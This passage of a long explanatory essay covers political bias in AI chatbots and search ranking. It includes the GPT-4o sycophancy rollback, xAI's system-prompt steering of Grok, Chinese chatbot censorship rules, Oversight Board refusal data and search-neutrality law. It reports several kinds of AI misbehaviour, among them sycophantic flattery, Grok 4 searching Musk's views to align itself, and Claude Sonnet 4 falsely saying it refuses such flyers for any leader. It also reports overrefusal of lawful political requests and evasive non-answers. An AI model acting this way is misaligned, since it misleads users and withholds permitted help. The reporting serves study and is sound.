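The leftover structure is not a bias in itself, since a model that could not tell Republican arguments from Democratic ones could not summarise either. A reader who gets a balanced answer is not harmed by the model's ability to write a partisan one. The concern is that something might reconnect this structure to the model's stances. In earlier experiments that Tam describes, pushing the finished model along the whole partisan direction, instead of along a single feature, did make it reverse its stance on some questions,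 so the connection was not completely cut. Tam suggests that a long conversation in which the model works out the user's politics might have a similar effect, but did not test this.

The study covers one fairly small model and five features that Tam chose by reading tweets. Because the partisan score comes from the finished model, it can show that the original model's scores were more spread out, but not whether they were more Republican or more Democratic. Llama's post-training included both fine-tuning and preference training, and comparing the original and finished models cannot separate their effects. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning may have caused much of the change.

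### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Tam's finished model wrote balanced text when it was free to do so, but many questionnaire studies have found that chatbots lean left. Hagendorff accepts that finding and argues that a well-trained model could not do otherwise. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. In practice, training a model to be harmless means training it to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These are central concerns of progressive ethics. Developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, to which conservatives give more weight.
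3. Training a model to be honest means training it to follow the best evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
4. The lean enters during post-training as a result of these aims, so a developer can remove it only by making the model less harmless or less honest.

If Hagendorff is right, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are unintentionally arguing for worse models. In Hagendorff's view, real neutrality would imply indifference to harm. The argument is most persuasive where a political dispute depends on a fact. A chatbot that became vague about whether vaccines work, to avoid seeming partisan, would be less honest and could lead to someone's death.

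The second step describes current guidelines, and guidelines can change. Hagendorff grants that a right-wing version of alignment might stress community, authority and sacredness, but observes that developers do not currently consider them. People can also appeal to harm on either side of a political dispute. Opponents of abortion say it harms the unborn, and supporters of strict policing point to the victims of crime. Someone has to decide which harms count and how much, and a model trained on a different decision could lean another way.

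A model's caution does not always favour the left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the questions from Swiss referendums. Their answers to the questionnaire were closest to the positions of left-wing parties, but their referendum votes were closest to those of two parties nearer the centre. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Training a model to avoid harm may partly teach it to be wary of change, a trait that isn't specific to the left or the right.

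The third step has some experimental support. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts and three sizes of model, and removed the little political content they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact collection and model size, the left-wing statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

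Hagendorff cites this result and suggests that it probably comes from scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. The breakdown by topic does not fit that explanation well. These truth-trained models leaned left much more strongly on labour unions than on climate change, and they favoured right-wing statements on taxes and the death penalty. Whether unions should have more power is largely a question of values, so a preference for accurate statements should not decide it. Fulay and colleagues found that the style of the true statements mostly could not account for the lean, and they left the cause open.

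There is also evidence that a political leaning can make a model less accurate. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. On 878 questions, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, and the published finding matched one of them. The models were right 70% of the time when the finding matched the interventionist view and 60% when it matched the free-market view. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on interventionist findings, though two Claude models were slightly more accurate on free-market ones.

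Findings that matched the interventionist view made up 58% of the sample, so some of the gap may come from models guessing the more likely answer when unsure. The gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. If even part of it is a real lean, a more honest model would lean less to the left on these questions.

The fourth step conflicts with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most models' positions already tracked their training data before post-training. In OLMo 3, those positions pointed the same way at every stage, and the correlation rose only from just over 0.9 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data did take significantly stronger positions than the pretraining data on five of eight issues, so post-training probably strengthened an existing lean. However, Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models started further to the right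 and moved left during fine-tuning, as Hagendorff's account would predict.

If the lean were a necessary result of good training, removing it should make the model worse in some other way. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a subtle form of it. They gave models matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics and compared the answers. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long and broad critique. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms with several qualifications. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and the slant appears only when the two are compared.

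Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded useful answers whose framing fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. On matched pairs, the model's score for even-handed framing rose from 21% to 62%, and its score for usefulness rose from 52% to 95%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model they tested. The model's policy preferences also moved toward the centre.

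This is good evidence that developers can reduce a lean without making a model evasive. But another AI model wrote the left and right sample answers, so any slant in them would have shifted the midpoint. Phan and colleagues also point out that the midpoint is not necessarily the position most people would accept. Hagendorff could reply that a model trained toward the midpoint has become less honest wherever one side has the facts wrong, and tests of symmetry cannot rule that out. The evidence therefore suggests that post-training tends to preserve or strengthen a left lean with the data and guidelines developers have mostly used, but this is not inevitable because developers could choose different ones.

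### Approval by society and approval by the user

In the meat example, training pushed the model toward one answer for everyone. Training can also reward a model for telling each person what they want to hear, so the vegan and the cattle farmer get different answers. Researchers call this *sycophancy*.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

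OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction.

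The thumbs-up signal combined ratings from a great many people, so in a sense it measured public approval. But each person was rating an answer to their own question, often about their own plans or opinions. If people tend to reward agreement, a model can learn from the combined ratings to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Roughly, training makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers it already tends to give, those that agree with the user score higher on average. They found that agreeing answers often do score higher. Their proposed correction subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from growing.

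OpenAI's response to the episode drew on both kinds of approval. It promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, so that each could choose what suited them. It also said it was looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the default behaviour, so that the default would reflect more than individual users' reactions.

A model's political leaning can also be hard to separate from its tendency to agree with the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six models and changed only what the asker said about themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93% when the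 asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the paper's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

In a follow-up, the models usually guessed that an asker who gave no introduction was a researcher or pollster, and 75% of the time they answered that this person wanted the response Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore suspect that some of the apparent left lean comes from models fitting their answers to what the person running the test seems to want. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The uneven shift may also have a simpler cause, since models that already sided with Democrats on about three quarters of the questions had little room to move further left.

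## Grok and Chinese chatbots: answers tuned to an owner's or a government's approval

With preference training, it can be hard to tell who wanted a given slant. It is easier with Grok and Chinese chatbots, because someone with power over the system has said how it should answer. Grok is the chatbot that xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, runs inside the social network X. Elon Musk controls both and has often publicly complained about Grok's answers. In China, the government sets legal limits on chatbots' answers.

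### Grok's changing instructions

xAI says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". Musk's usual complaint is that it is too "woke". The best-documented attempts to change it date from 2025, and xAI made most of them in the system prompt, where a sentence of plain English can take effect the same day.

In February, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. In May, an employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began raising the subject unprompted. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that xAI called the May change unauthorised, disabled it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

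The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, using the different system prompts that xAI had given it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. Because the questions stayed the same, the differences between the answers mostly reflect the changes in the prompts.

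Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics" when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, a user on X objected to a Grok post that called right-wing violence more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. With that prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Both claims could be true, since one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people. But the answer moved toward Musk's view after he complained, and there is no sign that new evidence prompted the change.

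Musk sometimes intervened over a single answer. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

Within days of the July change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. It partly blamed a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so the disclosure xAI had promised in May was incomplete.

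By 11 July, more than half of the answers in the Times test had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). System prompts therefore let Musk change Grok's answers quickly but not precisely.

The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI seemed to have removed that permission from Grok 4, its new model. Both reports could be right, because xAI keeps separate prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot that replies on X.

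Grok 4 also deferred to Musk without being told to. The Decoder reported that its reasoning included a search for Musk's views when it was asked about US immigration policy, but not when it was asked about the best type of mango. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked up what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on what either had said. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that other models similarly defer to whoever is testing them.

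It is unclear how open xAI has remained. In August 2026, SpaceXAI still listed a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But in April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so he apparently did not count xAI's collection. The prompts may also soon explain less of what users see. In October, Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Its answers would reflect Anthropic's tuning as well as xAI's instructions.

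### Is xAI correcting an existing lean?

Musk's defence is that Grok was already biased and that xAI is removing the bias. His complaint about Grok "parroting legacy media" amounts to a claim that it inherited its bias from a left-leaning press, which it learned from and searches. This is plausible, since Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in training data and many tests find one in chatbots.

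The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that xAI's instructions caused the slant in the public version. But it doesn't show that the business version is unbiased, because anyone who thinks ChatGPT and Gemini lean left will think the same of a model that resembles them.

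The problem with this defence is how xAI made the corrections. Some of its published instructions are reasonable, such as using diverse sources that represent all parties and supporting any politically incorrect claim with evidence. But to remove a lean, xAI needed to check all of Grok's answers against a baseline other than Musk's opinion. Musk instead picked out individual answers he disliked. Telling Grok to distrust the media can also replace one slanted source with another. Fortune (2025) describes an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

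### What the Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main duties they impose. AI services must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

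Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

The Measures don't say how to test a chatbot for socialist values. A technical document of 2024, TC260-003, turned the duties into numbers, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer should not use a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The developer also tests the finished model on sets of questions:

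- At least 90% of its answers to a general set must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

The last set has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question and has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

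Developers can comply at several stages. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, during which the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages. Another company, 360, improved its software for recognising and blocking politically sensitive content. Such a filter can work separately from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some questions put to DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own service produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

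### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating each question up to 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who doesn't know who Liu was might not notice the error, whereas a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

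Chinese models might answer differently simply because they learned from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on less sensitive questions, so general technical weakness probably does not explain it. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the Measures, refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

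Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. In one case, the Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed a user with the same request about Chinese cities to official channels. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

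The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people, even in support of the government. They refused 23.6% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 53.7% of requests to mobilise others behind one. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed posts that could bring people together, but often allowed criticism. The chatbots blocked criticism more often, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of them as posing no risk of organising people. Developers may be overcautious because they risk more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a permitted one, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

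They also found that counting refusals can understate the restriction. For requests in Chinese, 23% of the models' answers avoided giving the requested help without openly refusing, for instance by pointing to official channels, compared with 2% for requests in English.

### Models that would not criticise certain leaders

American models can also be reluctant to criticise governments that restrict speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, studied this reluctance. The Associated Press (*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*) and Euronews (*AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*) reported on the study on 16 July 2026. A trust funded by Meta pays for the Board, and one of the models studied was Meta's, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

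The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026 with seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

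Two of the requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
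| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer all five times for Donald Trump and for King Charles, but never for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, its reply included the false statement that it refuses such requests for any political figure, "regardless of country". A user who asked about only one leader could not have known this was false.

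When researchers asked for opinions, the models refused equally often for places with permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. DeepSeek-V3 favoured China's authorities in all 60 of its usable responses. Grok 4 Fast favoured the authorities in 2% of its responses about China and 3% of those about the US, but in 49% of those about Taiwan. The Board used its own generic system prompt, so these results don't show how Grok answers on X.

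### How restrictions spread to models made elsewhere

The Board could not determine why American models behaved this way. It suggests a mixture of biases in the training data, later alignment training and companies' caution about legal risk.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that state media affects training data. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open training dataset, for text that overlapped with articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching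 documents.

Waight and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on some of these articles. After training on 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models show a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about 50% of the time for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, the models' answers about a government tended to be more favourable in the country's own language when the press there was less free.

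When an American company trains a chatbot on this text, the chatbot picks up a slant that the Chinese government chose for its own media. Waight and colleagues think this effect has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to try to cause it on purpose.

This mechanism doesn't fully explain the missing flyers. It makes models more favourable to a government mainly in that government's language, but the Board asked in English, and many models simply refused. Safety training may be a better explanation. When models said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, their reasoning mentioned risk 57% of the time, compared with 12% for permissive governments. A protest flyer could endanger someone in Riyadh, but it is legal in Brisbane, and the researchers were asking from Australia.

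Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, so the refusals probably reflect the political sensitivity of anything connected with China rather than local law. Developers can avoid such refusals, whatever the cause. Of Google's two models, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive places.

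Restrictions can also spread when companies build products on someone else's model. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction learned by the model is copied along with it, unlike a filter that a developer runs on its own service. When the Board used DeepSeek's models through Google's cloud with the extra content filters switched off, their answers still favoured China's authorities, so at least part of that slant must be in the models themselves.

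### Who decides, who can tell and who can leave

At xAI, Musk can have an answer changed overnight. No published evidence suggests that anyone outside the company has to agree, although public outrage led to quick reversals. In China, the government sets the limits and can fine or close a company that ignores them, while developers decide how to apply them to particular questions. It isn't clear that anyone decided on the American models' refusals.

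Users of Grok and Chinese chatbots cannot easily tell when an answer has been steered. China publishes its rules, and xAI has published many of its prompts, but the answers rarely mention either. In one prompt, xAI instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and added that there was "no need to repeat this to the user". ChatGLM declined some of Pan and Xu's questions with the reply that it could only provide "objective information". Publishing rules helps researchers and journalists most, but a short notice on the affected answer would be more useful to ordinary users. The Board recommends such a notice wherever a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced the output.

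The clearest difference between Grok and Chinese chatbots is that people who dislike Grok can switch to ChatGPT or Gemini. Switching changes little within China, which has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023 and requires every chatbot that launches legally there to follow the same rules. People outside China can avoid Chinese models, but only if they know which model an app uses.

### Is this different from tuning toward majority approval?

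The same techniques can tune a chatbot toward an owner's views or the majority's. Preference training can nearly eliminate an answer that a large minority of raters wanted, and those raters may not care much whether a majority or an owner was responsible. Musk could add that many of Grok's users on X share his views, so tuning Grok toward those views also seeks public approval, but from a different public.

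The Chinese case differs from the others because it involves coercion. A company that tunes toward the majority can lose users to a competitor that doesn't, but the Chinese government can stop such a competitor from operating. xAI can't do this, so in this respect Grok is closer to an ordinary commercial chatbot.

Another difference is whether the answers are about the people whose approval they are tuned to win. The Chinese government restricts what chatbots tell citizens about the Chinese government, and for a time Grok would not name Musk as a source of misinformation. In both cases the tuning protected the government or the owner from criticism that users might have wanted to hear. A majority can also dislike hearing about its own faults, but it can rarely order a particular answer removed. By this test, Grok's instruction about Musk was worse than its shift to the right on economic questions,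 even though the shift affected far more answers. Any developer that made its chatbot play down complaints about the company would fail the same test, however popular its other answers were.

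## Search ranking and the dispute over search neutrality

People accused Google of tuning its results in its own favour long before it had a chatbot. In 2005 Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site. According to *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), Google changed its search algorithm on 26 June 2006, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to positions in the 70s. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. The Raffs later started the campaign for *search neutrality*, the demand that a search engine rank results without favouring its own services or views.

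### Why every ranking has preferences

A search engine has to rank some pages above others. Google's usual defence is that it favours the relevant ones. Phillips-Brown argues that relevance cannot settle the order alone, because it combines several qualities. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure storm. Another explains how they form only briefly but covers Hurricane Katrina, which far more people discuss. The first page is more informative, but the second covers a more popular topic.

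A search engine has to weigh qualities such as information and popularity against each other. If page A scores 9 for information and 3 for popularity, and page B scores 5 and 8, equal weights put page B ahead by 6.5 to 6. If information counts for 70% of the total, page A wins by 7.2 to 5.9. Both rankings use only relevance, so whoever chooses between them needs a reason other than relevance.

The searcher's purpose sometimes settles the weights, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that would settle them. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide what should be equal, as with the pictures of chief executives. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editor draws one of the six names, the candidates have equal chances, but the interview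 is twice as likely to go to a Republican. If the editor draws a party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight.

The narrower demand for search neutrality allows a search engine to have preferences, but not to put its owner's interests ahead of its users' needs. Phillips-Brown makes this more precise by distinguishing two roles for outside values. A value *complements* relevance when it settles a choice that relevance leaves open, and *overrides* relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Outside values unavoidably complement relevance, but the Raffs suspected that they were overriding it.

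Overriding relevance can also improve search results. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a Holocaust denial page from a neo-Nazi site. Google explained that its algorithms ranked pages by relevance, and a page that denies the Holocaust is relevant to that question. It later removed the page from the results because the content was false, a deliberate steer toward truth that few users would want undone.

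### Grimmelmann's objections and the replies

The law professor James Grimmelmann is the best-known critic of search neutrality. His chapter *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* examines eight things campaigners might mean by the term and rejects all of them as a basis for regulation. The table condenses the summary in The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*.

| Principle | What it asks of a search engine | Grimmelmann's objection |
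|---|---|---|
| Equality | Treat all websites alike | People use search engines because they tell websites apart |
| Objectivity | Return only correct results | Users want different things, so no ranking is correct for everyone |
| Bias | Do not distort the web | The web is commercial and full of spam, and a search engine that added no judgement would reproduce that |
| Traffic | Do not cut off sites that depend on visitors | No site has a right to its old position |
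| Relevance | Satisfy users as well as possible | Search engines already compete to do this, and regulators could not measure it |
| Self-interest | Do not favour the owner's business | Disclosing commercial ties is sensible, but that is an ordinary legal rule |
| Transparency | Publish the algorithm | Spammers would exploit it |
| Manipulation | Never adjust the rank of a single site | Google must be able to act against individual cheats |

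Grimmelmann's later blog post, *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (The Laboratorium, 2012), describes one such cheat, a seller of glasses who provoked furious reviews because the attention raised his site in Google's results. Google responded with a change aimed at sites like his. It could not correct such ranking mistakes if it had to write its rules without knowing whom they would affect.

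The same post addresses the narrower demand that Google not change its algorithm to favour itself at rivals' expense. Google admitted that it penalised price-comparison sites, but Grimmelmann thinks many of them were near-copies that merely got between shoppers and shops. Many changes that help Google also help users. A map at the top of a restaurant search, for example, promotes Google's own map service and saves the user a click. Another defence of Google, *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?*, argues that Google's market share cannot be the cause of search bias, because smaller search engines also control what they show and how.

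Grimmelmann's main complaint is that nobody can punish a departure from neutrality without first defining neutral. Foundem's high rank on Yahoo doesn't prove that Google ranked it wrongly, because Yahoo may have been wrong instead. Phillips-Brown agrees that a neutral ranking is impossible but proposes judging a search engine by its own stated aim. If Google says it ranks by relevance but places its own page above a rival's page that it judges more relevant, it has failed by its own standard, and showing this doesn't require knowing the ideal ranking.

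This is hard to prove, since outsiders rarely see how Google assessed the two pages. Balkinization's *Dilemmas of Domination* (2009) argued that this secrecy was itself a concern in the Foundem case, even if Google had ranked the site fairly. On The Laboratorium (2011), a reader commenting on Grimmelmann's announcement of the chapter proposed, as a compromise, that search engines publish their algorithms after a delay, once they were of little use to spammers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale went further in testimony to the US House of Representatives. Search companies wanted the law to make telephone and cable companies carry everyone's traffic on equal terms, and Pasquale thought the law should impose similar duties on them too.

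Grimmelmann's later work comes closer to these critics than the table suggests. In a column for Communications of the ACM, *What to Do About Google?*, Grimmelmann compares three views of a search engine:

- As a conduit, like a telephone network, it owes websites equal treatment.
- As an editor, like a newspaper's, it may promote whatever it likes.
- As an advisor, like a hotel concierge, it owes the user honest help.

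Grimmelmann prefers the third. A concierge may recommend the hotel's own restaurant if the guest is likely to enjoy it, but not because the chef has bribed him. Likewise, Google deceives its users if it demotes sites that it knows they prefer and puts its own pages in their place. This is very close to Phillips-Brown's idea of overriding relevance. The two disagree about the word "neutrality", but both would condemn the same conduct and would need evidence of what Google knew.

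The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, looked for such evidence and did not find enough. It dropped its investigation of search bias in January 2013, concluding that the changes Google's competitors complained about could plausibly count as improvements to its results.

### American courts: rankings as opinion and speech

Websites and writers who sued search engines directly also lost. Search King ran a network that sold advertising space on other people's websites. It set its prices by PageRank, Google's score for a page's importance, and competed with Google's advertising business. In 2002 it sued Google, alleging that the company had deliberately lowered its score and so interfered with its contracts. Google restored the score that November, but Search King continued the suit "as a matter of principle", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google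 wins search rankings case*.

In January 2003, a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to do anything while Search King's lawsuit against it was pending. The court reasoned that a page's rank is an opinion about its importance. Internet Library's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* explains that Search King could not base its claim on an opinion, because the First Amendment, which protects speech from the US government, also protects opinions. The court dismissed the case in May, calling the rankings "fundamentally subjective in nature".

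Google told users that its rankings were objective but told the court that they were subjective opinions. Search King's lawyer found the second claim hard to reconcile with the first and with Google's patent on PageRank. In a comment quoted in Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, the lawyer asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. Both of Google's descriptions can be partly true, because a formula applies the same calculation to every page, but people chose what it should calculate.

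In the second case, New York residents who had published articles and recordings about the democracy movement in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for $16 million. They alleged that Baidu blocked such material from its results in the United States at the request of the Chinese government. They relied mainly on civil rights laws and on laws that require businesses to serve everyone equally.

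Judge Jesse Furman (2014), in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, assumed that all of this was true and dismissed the case anyway. He relied on two Supreme Court decisions. One struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they criticised. The other held that parade organisers could exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey, even though they had not created the floats themselves. He concluded that someone who selects and arranges other people's speech has rights of their own, and that a search engine does this when it decides which pages to show and in what order.

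There was a precedent on the other side. The Supreme Court had applied a less demanding test to a rule that cable companies must carry local television stations. Furman gave three reasons why that decision did not help the plaintiffs:

- The Court had regarded cable companies largely as conduits for other people's programmes, but the plaintiffs themselves said that Baidu chose results by their politics.
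- A cable company could cut a station off from its viewers, but anyone dissatisfied with Baidu could use Google or Bing.
- The cable rule applied whatever a station broadcast, but the plaintiffs wanted the court to penalise Baidu for the views it left out.

The plaintiffs' evidence of bias therefore worked against them, because showing that Baidu had chosen a political side made its results look more like protected speech. The allegation that Baidu acted for the Chinese government made no difference. A company can thus have a constitutional right in New York to the kind of steering that Chinese law requires of chatbots in China.

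A user who doesn't know that something is missing has no reason to try another search engine, which weakens Furman's point about switching. Furman also left open whether competition law could apply to a search engine, and whether a company could be liable for false statements about how its search works, so the ruling wasn't a general licence to slant results. These were trial-court decisions, though the Supreme Court took a similar view of how social networks arrange their feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

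### The European rule against self-favouring

European regulators took the approach that Furman left open, treating Google less as a speaker than as a dominant business that might be shutting out competitors. In 2013 they nearly agreed to a mild settlement in which Google would have labelled its own specialised results more clearly and added some links to rivals. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking Google Shopping above rival comparison sites, including Foundem, that did not deserve to rank lower. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the Commission found that Google's financial interest had overridden relevance.

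An antitrust case of this kind takes years and examines past conduct. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, instead sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not favour its own services and products over similar ones from other companies when ranking them, or when finding and indexing pages for that ranking. It must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.

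On 23 July 2026 the Commission decided that Google Search was breaking this rule. *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, favoured its own services in the rankings, including those for comparing prices and for finding flights, trains and places to stay. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million that day, as reported in Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

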